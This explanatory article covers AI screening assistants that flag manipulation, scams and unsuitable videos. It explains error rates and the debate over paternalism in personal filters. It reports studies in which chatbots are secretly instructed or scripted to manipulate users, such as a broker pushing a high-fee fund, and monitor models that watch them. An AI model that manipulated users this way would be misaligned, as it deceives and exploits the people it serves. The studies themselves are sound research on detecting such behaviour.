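# Language models as screening tools for harmful or manipulative content

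## What a screening assistant does and how its errors are counted

A screening assistant is an AI system that reviews incoming material on someone's behalf and warns about, hides, rewrites or reports some of it. The material can be a text message, a web page, a video or a chatbot's reply. Online services have filtered what people see since the early 1990s, at first with lists of banned words. Newer systems use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can compare a passage with a written rule and explain the result in ordinary sentences. Some adults choose a filter for themselves, while a parent, school or company usually chooses one for a child.

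In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had paid adult participants discuss with an AI broker which of three simulated funds to invest in. The participants wanted the highest return, but the broker had a hidden instruction to push a worse fund with a high broker's fee. A second language model, called a warden, read the exchange after each of the broker's messages and either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. One note pointed out that the broker kept playing down expected value (a fund's average payoff over many tries) and advised the participant to stick to the calculations already done. The warden could not block or change the broker's messages.

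A screening assistant can also check a video before anyone in the family has seen it. *YouthCare* (2025) interviewed eleven pairs of parents and children. A ten-year-old girl said she sometimes came across gory content, and the parent of a nine-year-old complained about having to watch everything first. The paper's tool does this checking for the parent. It feeds the video's sound and pictures to a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input), which judges the video against the family's own settings and public age standards and gives its reasons.

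Every designer of a screening assistant has to make four choices: whom the assistant serves, who writes the criterion, what follows a flag (the judgement that an item is harmful, manipulative or unsuitable), and where the software runs. Depending on these choices, an adult may get a warning note that they can ignore, while a child whose filter removes videos may never learn which ones are missing.

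### The four design choices

The person whose screen the software watches is not always the person it serves. The warden works for the adult in the chat, and YouthCare for parent and child jointly. GoGuardian, a monitoring program for schools, works for the school. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group known as EFF, analysed tens of thousands of its results in 2023 and found that it regularly flagged counselling sites, college websites and pages about sexual health. A social network's moderation system serves the network. A chatbot company could also screen its own chatbot, but then the company that profits from a sale would be grading the sales talk. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, kept their monitor separate from the chatbot for this reason. (Theirs takes the form of a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks.)

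Someone also has to define what counts as bad. The researchers instructed the warden to step in over false urgency, guilt, impersonated authority or pressure that grows after the person resists, and to keep quiet when its concerns are speculative. YouthCare lets parents and children weight keywords from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like), on top of common guidelines such as the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Developers can also use ready-made policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces some on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and "harmful body ideals", with input from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. OpenAI says it published them because even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too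 broad. A developer who adopts such a policy unchanged saves a lot of work but lets OpenAI and its advisers decide, for example, which body ideals count as harmful.

The mildest response to a flag is advice, and a label goes a little further. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that puts a tag under a chatbot's message, naming the type of pressure. A user who opens the tag sees the suspect words highlighted and the tactic named, such as flattery or an appeal to scarcity. Other systems hide the item, replace pushy wording with something neutral, or report it to a third party such as a parent or teacher. The same mistake does more harm with some of these responses than with others. A mistaken note takes the reader a few seconds to read. If a page is wrongly hidden, the reader misses the information on it and cannot contest a decision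 they don't know was made. After a wrong report, a student may have to explain to a teacher why they were reading about therapy.

The last choice is whether the assistant runs on the user's own device or on a company's server. A server can run a larger model, but the company then receives a copy of each private message. The warden in the broker experiment was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, and Wachowiak and colleagues suggest local models as a possible solution to the privacy problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) so that a later version could run on the user's machine, though in their experiment it ran on the researchers' server. Smaller models make local use more practical. *CoPE* (2025) presents a content-labelling model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which can run without a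 high-end graphics card. It takes under 200 milliseconds per item on an A100, a data-centre chip, and would presumably be slower on an ordinary laptop.

### How an item becomes a verdict

The software first has to capture the item, and the amount it captures affects what it can detect. The classifier behind AI Watchdog, a program that sorts items into categories, receives one user message and the chatbot's reply at a time, while the warden receives the whole conversation so far. Smith and colleagues point to evidence that small manipulative cues build up over repeated exchanges, which favours capturing the whole conversation. For example, a ninth compliment just before a request for money suggests manipulation more strongly than a single compliment does.

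A language model can take text directly, but video needs preparation first. YouthCare's software splits a video into sound and frames, turns the sound into time-stamped subtitles, and keeps only the frames that differ enough from one another to add something new. It then lines up the subtitles with the frames and gives both to the multimodal model. This saves a lot of computation, but the model can't assess anything that appears only in a discarded frame.

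*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to screen still images. A fast image classifier and an object detector process the picture, and a text reader extracts any words printed on it. A language model then receives only the names of the detected objects and the extracted words, so it cannot reason about objects the detector missed. The full process takes about 120 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the two rival models that process the image directly.

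Next comes the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task out formally. The model receives a single input made of three parts, an instruction, a policy and the content, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy:

P(violation | instruction, policy, content)

A screening assistant returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, explains how to write a policy for an open-weight model that applies whatever policy it receives. The guide recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what does not, and a few short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which can lead to false positives. In early tests, the best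 length was 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly a page, and adding more policies to the same prompt made the model slightly less accurate. A family that uses one filter for violence, gambling, diet videos and scams would therefore lose a little accuracy.

The verdict can be just a 0 or 1, or it can cite the rule and add a sentence of justification. OpenAI recommends asking for the justification because, it says, the model then reasons more carefully. The warden's output is always a risk level followed by two or three sentences that include one concrete action. The rest of the software acts on this output, for example by showing the note or hiding the video.

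Large models are slow and expensive, so many systems run a cheap classifier first and send only the doubtful items to the large model. OpenAI does this internally, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes the same arrangement on big platforms, where language models typically handle sarcasm, cultural nuance and other grey areas. If the cheap classifier passes a harmful item as safe, the large model never checks it. OpenAI's front-line classifiers therefore let through as little harmful material as possible, even though this means forwarding a lot of harmless material.

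### From banned words to written policies

In late November 1995 America Online, then the largest commercial online service in the United States, began removing the word "breast" under its rule against vulgar language. One patient on its breast cancer bulletin board called the ban "potentially life-threatening", and another asked whether they now had to write "hooter cancer survivors". After several days of protest, the company called the ban an error and reversed it. Thompson (1995), in *`BREAST' RULED DECENT, LET BACK ON-LINE*, also reported that the rival service Prodigy had since 1992 used a scanner that returned to its sender any note containing one of 30 to 50 banned words, without a person reading it. CompuServe, worried about libel, restricted proper names, so coin traders could no longer offer Roosevelt dimes.

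A word list cannot distinguish a word used as an insult from the same word used as a diagnosis. Trained classifiers, which came next, did better. People labelled thousands of examples by hand, and the program learned the patterns that separated them. But whenever a rule changed, people had to label examples again and retrain the classifier. Kath and colleagues also note that such classifiers often missed sarcasm, cultural context and coded language that breaks the rules without an obviously toxic word.

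A language model that follows a written policy does not need retraining when the rules change. Whoever runs it edits the policy, and the new rule applies to the next item. In principle, the policy can state that medical discussion of the body is fine, and the model can recognise medical discussion it has not seen before. Older tools are still useful, though. According to OpenAI's own guide, a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on the task it was trained for, and at lower cost. Word lists are also still in use. EFF's research page *GoGuardian* describes a keyword dictionary that flags health articles, sometimes because of words in a page's source code that no student could have seen.

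### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, whereas persuasion offers reasons they can assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates the two by noting that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. For example, a broker who shows that a fund has the best average payoff invites the client to check the claim, while one who says that hesitating would let the team down hopes the client won't scrutinise it.

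The definition can be hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours) and nagging, but notes that people may disagree about some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious in practice.

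Some of the warden's mistakes show why software has trouble telling honest advice from manipulation. In one investment chat, the AI broker was honest and recommended the fund with the best expected payoff. The warden warned the user anyway, because the broker kept emphasising that fund and had asked a leading question. In a hiring exercise, an honest adviser raised doubts about the user's favourite candidate, and the warden misclassified this as an attempt to overturn the decision. A dishonest adviser could have written much the same sentences. The difference is a hidden aim, which a screener that reads only the conversation has to guess.

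"Unsuitable for a child" is a different criterion from "deceptive". A gory video may deceive nobody and still be wrong for a ten-year-old. Suitability depends on the content and the child's age, and families and cultures will set different standards.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A screener can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless item. A miss is a harmful item that gets through without a flag. Two ratios summarise the damage, and people mix them up constantly:

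- Recall is the share of harmful items that the screener flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.

When a model outputs a probability, its operator sets the cut-off for a flag, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The choice of model also affects which error is more common. Kath and colleagues describe a comparison of older systems in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled content as abusive too often, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML did so too rarely. These tendencies held across several datasets.

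Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are harmful. For example, a screener might have 90% recall and flag 5% of harmless messages. The table shows its results on 10,000 messages when 100 are manipulative and when 2,000 are.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 10 | 200 |
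| Harmless messages | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Precision | 15% | 82% |

The software is identical in both columns. At the lower base rate it produces more than five false alarms for every correct flag, simply because 5% of a very large pile of harmless messages outnumbers 90% of a small pile of manipulative ones. Somebody who receives 50 messages a day would see two or three false alarms daily and a correct warning about every other day. The general formula is:

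precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless items that the screener flags, which is 5% in the example. It would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be right, assuming a base rate of 1% and the same recall.

Test results often include two other figures, accuracy and the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that the screener judges correctly. It is very misleading when harm is rare. The screener in the left-hand column is about 95% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. A program that never flags anything therefore gets a low F1 score, but the score still changes with the base rate, as precision does.

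To pick a classifier for AI Watchdog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 90 chatbot turns, about a third of which were scripted to be manipulative. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 93% recall and 85% precision. The weakest reached perfect recall by flagging 84 of the 90 turns, which shows that recall on its own is close to meaningless.

The winning classifier then did worse in use. Each participant saw 28 turns, 10 of them designed to be manipulative, and the classifier averaged about 4.4 false alarms and 1.3 misses per person, for a recall of about 87%, a false-alarm rate of about 25% and a precision of about 66%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues prefer to call these errors disagreements with the script, since the chatbot did not always produce what the script intended. That is fair for some of the misses but explains few of the false alarms, because human coders found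 manipulation in only 2% of the turns that were meant to be neutral. If one turn in a hundred were manipulative, only three or four flags in a hundred would be correct at the same error rates.

Even a screener's false-alarm rate depends on what the harmless items look like. Panchal and colleagues tested KidsNanny on 1,054 images, of which 65% were unsafe. The full system wrongly flagged 123 of the 371 safe images, a false-alarm rate of 33%, but its precision was still about 83% because most of the images were unsafe. On a separate set of 11,685 images with no people in them, the false-alarm rate was only around 1%. In a child's feed with 1% unsafe images, precision could therefore be from about 3% to about 47%, depending on whether the harmless images resemble the borderline safe images in the first set or the easier ones in the second.

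Nobody has a good figure for the base rate of harmful or manipulative content in ordinary people's messages and chats. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark that found manipulative patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models, but its prompts were designed to elicit them. The base rate is much higher for a buyer who turns the screener on only for a chat with a seller they suspect than for someone who leaves it running all day, so the same program will give the suspicious buyer much more trustworthy warnings.

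### When human judges disagree

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which items are really harmful. For manipulation that somebody is usually a pair of human judges, and they do not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two judges might each flag 20% of items and give the same answer on 80% of all items. If they each flagged 20% at random, they would both flag an item 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% of items by chance. Their kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

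The two researchers who checked AI Watchdog's conversations did much better. Each flagged 47 of 150 turns, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. They actually agreed on 90.7%, for a kappa of 0.78. Their material was also easier to judge, because the chatbot had been instructed to do things like claim a lived memory or praise one hotel at length and dismiss the other in a single sentence. Subtler text is harder to agree on. Kath and colleagues report only moderate agreement among annotators on a large set of implicitly toxic statements, and some of that disagreement has little to do with carelessness. In another study they cite, people with a strong tendency to put themselves down marked significantly more messages as harmful. A screener tuned to one person's sense of harm will look inaccurate when judged by another's. Even with AI Watchdog's fairly blatant examples, a program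 that matched one coder perfectly would have disagreed with the other on about 9% of turns.

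## The argument for a filter that answers to its user, and the charge of paternalism

If careful judges disagree about which messages are manipulative, one option is to give each adult a screener that follows their own judgement. So far the case for this rests mainly on argument. Critics answer that software that decides what people read for their own good is paternalistic, and that choosing to install it does not always remove the paternalism.

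### Why each person might need their own model

*Guardian Angels* (2025, revised June 2026), by the pseudonymous American essayist on AI Gwern Branwen, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It opens with Gwern calling a great-aunt to ask to borrow her driveway during a long trip, and finding her voicemail full every time. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. The great-aunt got so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself to handle them, so her daughter screened everything for her.

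Gwern fears being in the same position within a few years, and sees no reason others would do better. Attackers anywhere can use open-weight models, which Gwern estimates are six to twelve months behind the best commercial ones. Gwern already struggles to detect simple AI-written junk and increasingly ignores emails from strangers.

An ordinary chatbot could take over the daughter's job, but Gwern thinks it would answer to its owner rather than its user. The owner earns money from adverts and subscriptions, and could earn far more by replacing the user's labour than by assisting it. The chatbot also has the same personality for everyone and knows very little about any one user. An instruction to email some passwords to Russia might be legitimate for some users, so a model built to serve everybody has no firm basis for refusing it.

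Gwern therefore proposes a "guardian angel", a language model trained to imitate one person's values, preferences and personality. It would check all incoming messages for attacks, including campaigns in which many fake sources back one another up. Gwern argues that the user could trust it because it would share the user's goals. Most of the essay, though, is about using the same model to get up to a hundred times more work done.

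Training a guardian angel would start with its user's emails, chat logs and past sessions. After that, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would change with every new piece of text, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Companies normally keep a chatbot's weights fixed between releases, so a user's correction lasts only as long as it stays in the conversation or in a short memory file. A guardian angel would keep the correction permanently, so if its user once explained that a pushy-sounding cousin is harmless, the cousin's later messages should get through. Mixing old material in with the new would keep the model from forgetting its earlier skills.

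The model would also ask questions, and Gwern would not trust a guardian angel that never did. He suggests running several versions of it and treating disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. If the versions disagreed about a message from an old schoolfriend who needs money, the software would ask the user and then train on the answer. It would ask many questions at first, gradually dropping to a few difficult ones a day.

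Gwern concedes that the proposal does not solve the general problem of giving AI systems good values, and that it solves the problem of divided loyalty only "weakly". Constant updating also makes the model more than three times as expensive to run as an ordinary one, and Gwern tells designers to plan for more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices. In summer 2026 Gwern was still exploring a first prototype, trained on an unusually large personal archive of writing.

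The story of the great-aunt also shows that screening can block legitimate callers. Gwern, a relative with an ordinary request, got through only by ringing the daughter.

Shared values do not guarantee safety, either. A model that imitated the great-aunt perfectly would presumably believe the same callers she did. To protect her, it has to follow what she would want after thinking it over rather than what she would do on the phone. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for social media. Revealed preferences are the ones people show by what they pick from the options in front of them. Considered preferences are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more options and could control their impulses. Someone may click on every furious post and still wish for a calmer feed.

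In principle, a language model can learn a user's considered preferences by asking about them. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) describes "attention guardians" that would discuss with users what those users want to want, and would learn from their explanations of why a post was unwelcome. Lazar adds that a guardian could be "modestly paternalistic" if it was open about this. But any guardian that acts on considered preferences will sometimes act against what its user is trying to do at that moment.

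### Filters trained by example and filters from a market

On a smaller scale, a browser extension could let its user highlight passages they would rather not have seen. A language model would learn to recognise similar text, and the browser would leave that text blank from then on. One person might keep several filters, switch between them and share the good ones with friends. No company would have to define what is objectionable, and the filter could detect a tone or style of argument that a list of muted words would miss.

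However, users can only highlight what they notice. This works well enough for a kind of political post they are tired of, but much less well for manipulation, because someone who has fallen for a charming message will not mark it as unwanted. Users also can't correct the browser when it blanks out harmless text, because they can't see what it removed.

Middleware, by contrast, leaves the work to specialists. In January 2020, Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Its November report proposed independent services that would form "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". A Facebook user could choose a fact-checking service or a news ranking as people choose a newspaper. The aim was largely political, since one chief executive would no longer decide how to handle hate speech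 and false news. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) restated the proposal in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, with Fukuyama as a contributor. They emphasise services that users can mix and match, and suggest that the same approach may soon apply to AI agents that act for their users.

The social network Bluesky already has something like this. Outside groups label posts, for example as gore or hate speech, and users decide for each label whether to hide the posts, see a warning or ignore the label. Hogg and colleagues call the early results mixed. Labelling teams struggled to keep up with requests, and disagreements led some to disband.

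Middleware for the big platforms depends on their permission. Block Together let Twitter users share lists of accounts they had blocked, until Twitter stopped letting people export the lists. Lazar and colleagues think middleware has stalled mainly because conventional ranking systems need records of what people click on, which platforms refuse to share. A language model can judge a post by reading it, so a filter built on one could work without those records. That removes one obstacle, but *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who build feeds for Bluesky, still describes it as unclear whether outside services can compete with a platform's own recommendations.

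Middleware has a clear advantage over a guardian angel because its provider can publish a standard and thousands of subscribers can complain when the service departs from it. Gwern accepts that only the user can judge how well a guardian angel imitates them. If it slowly drifts towards hiding every message that contains criticism, no outsider can notice.

### Choices people make and choices they are tricked into

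John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument against paternalism. Mill held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not solely for the adult's own good. He allowed an apparent exception when someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. A passer-by may pull them back, because they want to cross the river and do not want to fall into it. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought one should warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child or too agitated to think clearly.

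Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, built on this in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism prevents people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, or just long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides the free and informed choices of competent adults. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but the distinction carries over easily to software. A man who sends $5,000 to a caller he mistakes for his grandson has not chosen to give the money to a stranger, so a filter that stops the call protects the choice he meant to make. A woman who buys healing crystals may know that scientists think they do nothing. A filter that hides the crystal shop's newsletter for her own good, without her agreement, overrides her choice.

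Screening is easiest to defend when it targets manipulation, because manipulation works by making choices less voluntary. But this defence applies only when the screener flags correctly. If it mistakes honest advice for manipulation and blocks it, it interferes with a free choice, whatever its designer intended. When manipulation is rare, even a good screener can have a precision of 15%, so 85 of every 100 interventions would be mistakes like this.

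### Warning, hiding with a notice and hiding silently

Advice is the least troublesome response, because the reader still sees the message and decides what to do. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison because no buyer could want to remain unaware that it is poisonous. An accurate note that a seller's deadline is invented serves much the same purpose. But wording such as "only a fool would carry on" would shame the reader, which is one of the tactics the note is meant to expose. A note that names the tactic and highlights the suspect words gives the reader something to check.

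Hiding a message behind a notice goes further than a warning. The screen might show a grey box with a note that the software has hidden a message claiming that a bank account will close within the hour, and a button to show it. The reader can still see the message with one tap, but many people will never press the button, so the designer's choice of default will decide what they read. This is convenient for users who asked for it. If a phone company switches it on for everyone, it will also hide messages from adults who never agreed to it, and a plain warning would fit Mill's rule for uncertain dangers better.

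Silent hiding is much harder to justify, because the reader can't contest it or learn that the filter is making mistakes. It can also leave the reader in greater danger. Hogg and colleagues point out that hiding abuse from its target does little good if everyone else can still see it. Someone whose home address is circulating online needs to know, however unpleasant the posts are.

Even so, a notice can itself do harm. A notice that the filter has removed a betting advert reminds a gambler of betting, and a count of hidden messages shows a stalking victim that the stalker is still writing. A sensible compromise is a log that users can open when they choose, like an email spam folder. Spam filters hide messages without interrupting anyone, and few people feel wronged by them, presumably because they know the filter exists, where the messages went and how to get them back.

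### Consent given in advance

If paternalism means interfering without consent, a filter that someone chose, understands and can switch off does not seem paternalistic. The charge is harder to answer when the user later wants something different.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The great-aunt made a similar but milder arrangement with her daughter. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and does not let them back early. The defence is that enforcing the ban respects the gambler's own choice, because she had time to think when she signed up and knew her own habits, whereas when she wants to bet at midnight she is under exactly the pressure she was worried about.

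But the earlier decision is not always the better one. A reader replying to *Guardian Angels* on the forum LessWrong gave the examples of someone losing their faith and someone ending a marriage, who would at first want the model's help to stay and later its help to leave. If a believer asks for a filter that hides criticism of her religion, and a year later goes looking for that criticism, she may be having a moment of weakness or she may have changed her mind. The filter has no neutral way of telling which. Mill had a similar worry about permanent commitments. He argued that contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery should not be enforced, because freedom cannot include the freedom to give it up.

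It is also unclear what the user has agreed to. People consent to a description, such as "hide scams", and the model applies it to messages that nobody had in mind. Continual updates make this worse, because the model running in June is not quite the one the user accepted in January. A personal model could also start acting on predictions of what its user would choose, and even when a prediction is correct, the user has not made the decision. Another LessWrong reader imagined a model that cuts off the internet at 8 p.m. because its user would probably have done so anyway.

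Gwern responds to doubts like these by saying that the model should ask the user. Asking would prevent the 8 p.m. case, but it would help less with the gambler, whose answer depends on whether the question comes at breakfast or at midnight. Two of Gwern's principles also conflict here. One forbids any guidance that does not come from the user, while another requires the guardian angel to help its user develop their ideals and personality. A model that talks the gambler out of a bet arguably breaks the first principle by following the second.

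A fraudster who has courted someone online for weeks can tell them to turn the filter off. A filter that switches off at once is therefore weakest when its user most needs it, while one that can't be switched off leaves the user with no control over it. A delay deals with much of this problem. If cancelling takes 24 hours, an impulse may pass and a fraudster's invented deadline may expire, but anyone who has really changed their mind can turn the filter off the next day. This is close to what Feinberg allowed, an interruption just long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Advance consent can therefore justify a binding filter as long as users set a narrow rule themselves, the rule expires, and they can cancel it after a short wait, but it cannot justify an open-ended permission to act on the model's predictions of what they would want.

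### Who controls the filter, and what it keeps out

A filter that reads everything its user reads would be very valuable to whoever runs it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that agents run by today's dominant platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. A company that sells protection also has a reason to keep its customers slightly frightened, since a filter that never finds anything looks like a waste of money. Kapoor and colleagues argue for agents that users control, public access to computing power and to models that no platform owns, and open technical standards so that people can switch.

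Gwern wants a start-up to build the guardian angels. It would be funded by subscriptions, its founders would keep voting control, and its tamper-proof servers would be unable to hand over users' data. This avoids relying on advertisers but leaves the user dependent on a company. One LessWrong reader objected that anyone who hacked the servers could use the filters against the people they were meant to protect. Another replied that secure hardware and competition between several hosts could make the risk manageable, which seems plausible for data theft. Neither measure would reveal that a provider had quietly made the filter more lenient towards content from its business partners.

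Sylvain (2024), in *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control*, rejects this whole approach. He calls the campaign for middleware "laudable but mostly speculative" and argues that consumers cannot really control their experience in today's online economy. He prefers enforceable limits on service design and commercial surveillance. Zuckerman and Brickman (2024), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, see middleware as a way to complement policy while avoiding the free-speech questions that direct regulation raises. They have a point about speech. A law against invented deadlines in sales messages is feasible, but few people would want a law on which political posts are too manipulative to show. Sylvain's limits would probably protect users better from surveillance, since a filter doesn't affect the records a platform already keeps.

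The model also has its own biases. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that developers have typically shaped a model's values with feedback from fewer than 100 people, following guidelines from a handful of researchers. They cite an earlier system that put Western customs first when asked what a wedding looks like. A screener with similar biases might treat ordinary haggling as pressure, or a sincere religious appeal as an attempt to exploit guilt. Training the model on its user should correct some of this, but it may just replace the developer's bias with the user's, because language models already tend to echo the views in a prompt. A LessWrong reader who had tried to train models to match their own behaviour found the results "always extremely biased" and could not tell a model that shared their goals from one that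 flattered them. A filter that flattered its user would let agreeable manipulation through and flag unwelcome facts.

The most common complaint about middleware is that it would isolate users from disagreement. Hogg and colleagues imagine someone subscribing to a feed for the QAnon conspiracy theory. They also note that a platform can show a fact-check to everyone, while middleware shows it only to those who opted in. Soon after the original report, several critics raised the related objection that middleware would fail to stop toxic content and might intensify it, as Fukuyama (2021) acknowledges in *The Future of Platform Power*.

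Lazar and colleagues consider the fear of filter bubbles exaggerated. They argue that people can already limit themselves to like-minded sources, that most don't, and that a user could instruct an agent to include opposing views. The first reply offers limited reassurance, because living in a bubble currently takes some effort, whereas a filter could create one unasked from a few months of irritated clicks. The danger depends a lot on what the filter screens for. A filter for false deadlines and fake identities removes tactics that all sides use, so its user can still encounter every opinion in an honest form. A filter for "posts that annoy me" could remove honest opposing views too. Users could test their own filter by giving it a pushy message from their own side and checking whether it flags the message.

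Some senders will also write messages to mislead the screener. Gwern speculates that a model with a firm identity would be harder to fool, but Lazar and colleagues concede that no language model is immune.

### Losing the habit of judging for oneself

Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows stronger only with use. Several of the LessWrong readers similarly worried that guardian angels would speed up human disempowerment by doing most of people's thinking for them. Kirk and colleagues list dependency among the risks of personalised models, and note that companies could profit from it as social media companies profit from time spent scrolling.

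The usual reply is to design tools that give users practice. Forethought's *Design Sketches* include a coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. Lazar and colleagues want users to be able to ask why they saw something and edit the preference behind it. Both ideas require effort from users, and Lazar and colleagues admit that many people prefer a feed that requires none and that there is "no easy solution". Gwern's design has another weakness. Its questions make the user think, but it is supposed to ask fewer of them as the model improves, so the user gets less practice over time.

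Some dependence is harmless. Hardly anyone regrets losing the skill of sorting spam by hand, and the great-aunt was probably right to stop trusting herself. The greater concern is how people cope where the filter cannot help. Suppose a woman would see through 60% of manipulative approaches on her own, and her filter catches 87%, about the recall of the monitor in the AI Watchdog experiment. If she relied on it completely and believed whatever it let through, she would fall for 13% of the approaches made through screened channels, instead of 40%. But she would also fall for every approach the filter does not cover, such as one from a visitor at the door. If more than about 31% of approaches came that way, the filter would leave her worse off. Complete reliance is a deliberately extreme assumption, and nobody knows how close real users would come to it. If clear explanations taught her to recognise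 the tactics, her own judgement might even improve.

### What has to be measured

Nearly every dispute here turns on a quantity that argument cannot supply. Whether to hide messages is a good example. Let *c* be the cost of losing a harmless message and *h* the harm that hiding a manipulative one prevents. Hiding flagged messages does more good than harm if:

precision > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If blocking a genuine message is as bad as letting a scam through, more than half of the flags have to be correct for the filter to be worth using. For someone who is job-hunting, losing a genuine offer might be 20 times as bad as reading a scam, so the precision would have to exceed 95%. For the great-aunt, a successful scam might be ten times as bad as a missed call, so precision of about 9% would be enough. A screener with 15% precision would therefore help her but do the job-hunter more harm than good.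 This supports letting adults choose their own settings, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is accurate enough for a particular person.

Responding to objections to their proposal, Lazar and colleagues say that "the only decisive test is to prototype and evaluate full systems". Such tests have barely begun for guardian angels. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a draft written in response to Gwern, suggests giving a model a recording of ten posts a person scrolled past and checking whether it can predict the person's reactions. The test for Gwern's prototype is whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged. A model could pass both tests and still be poor at spotting fraud, because neither includes anyone trying to deceive the user.

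Gwern would go further and have each guardian angel evaluated by its user, as "the one judge whose opinion counts". That is reasonable for writing style but a serious problem for screening, because users will not notice the manipulation that worked on them, or the false alarms if the filter hides things silently. In practice, screeners therefore have to be tested on material that other people have already labelled.

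## Tests on text: can a model recognise manipulation, scams and grooming?

In a labelled test of a screener, people label each message in a set as harmful or harmless, and a model labels the same messages without seeing their answers. Researchers then compare the two sets of labels to calculate the model's recall, precision and false-alarm rate. Because the people's labels are the answer key, careful researchers have at least two people label the same messages and report how closely they agree.

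A test's difficulty depends on the question and the messages. "Does this reply invent a deadline?" is easier to answer than "Which manipulative tactic does this reply use?", and a blatant example is easier to judge than a borderline one. These differences probably explain most of the conflict between two tests from 2026. In one, a language model did barely better than chance at recognising manipulation, and in the other it was right about 95% of the time.

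### Why two tests of manipulation disagree

Smith and colleagues wanted a classifier for DISARM, their interface for tagging a chatbot's manipulative replies. Their chatbot could use 17 tactics to serve five hidden incentives, such as making the user dependent on it or extracting personal data. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, and a language model tried to label them from the text alone.

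The two authors' kappa ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which is moderate at best. The coders who checked AI Watchdog's more blatant material reached 0.78. The model's kappa with the authors was only 0.010 to 0.106, so nearly all of its agreement with them could have been chance. Smith and colleagues dropped the classifier and instead had the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, so that the interface could display the choice. A real manipulator would not disclose its tactics, so their later experiment with 488 adults tests the warnings but not the detection.

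The model judge in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, had an easier task. Outside experts, all university professors, helped the researchers choose eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The judge was given examples in its prompt and checked each reply for these cues. On clear examples labelled by two to five experts, it was 94.8% accurate, with 93.8% recall and 92.8% precision. These figures imply that about 39% of the examples contained the cue and that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

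The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 for each cue. The set had many borderline cases and no obviously harmless replies. Two people labelled each reply. Against their labels, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%.

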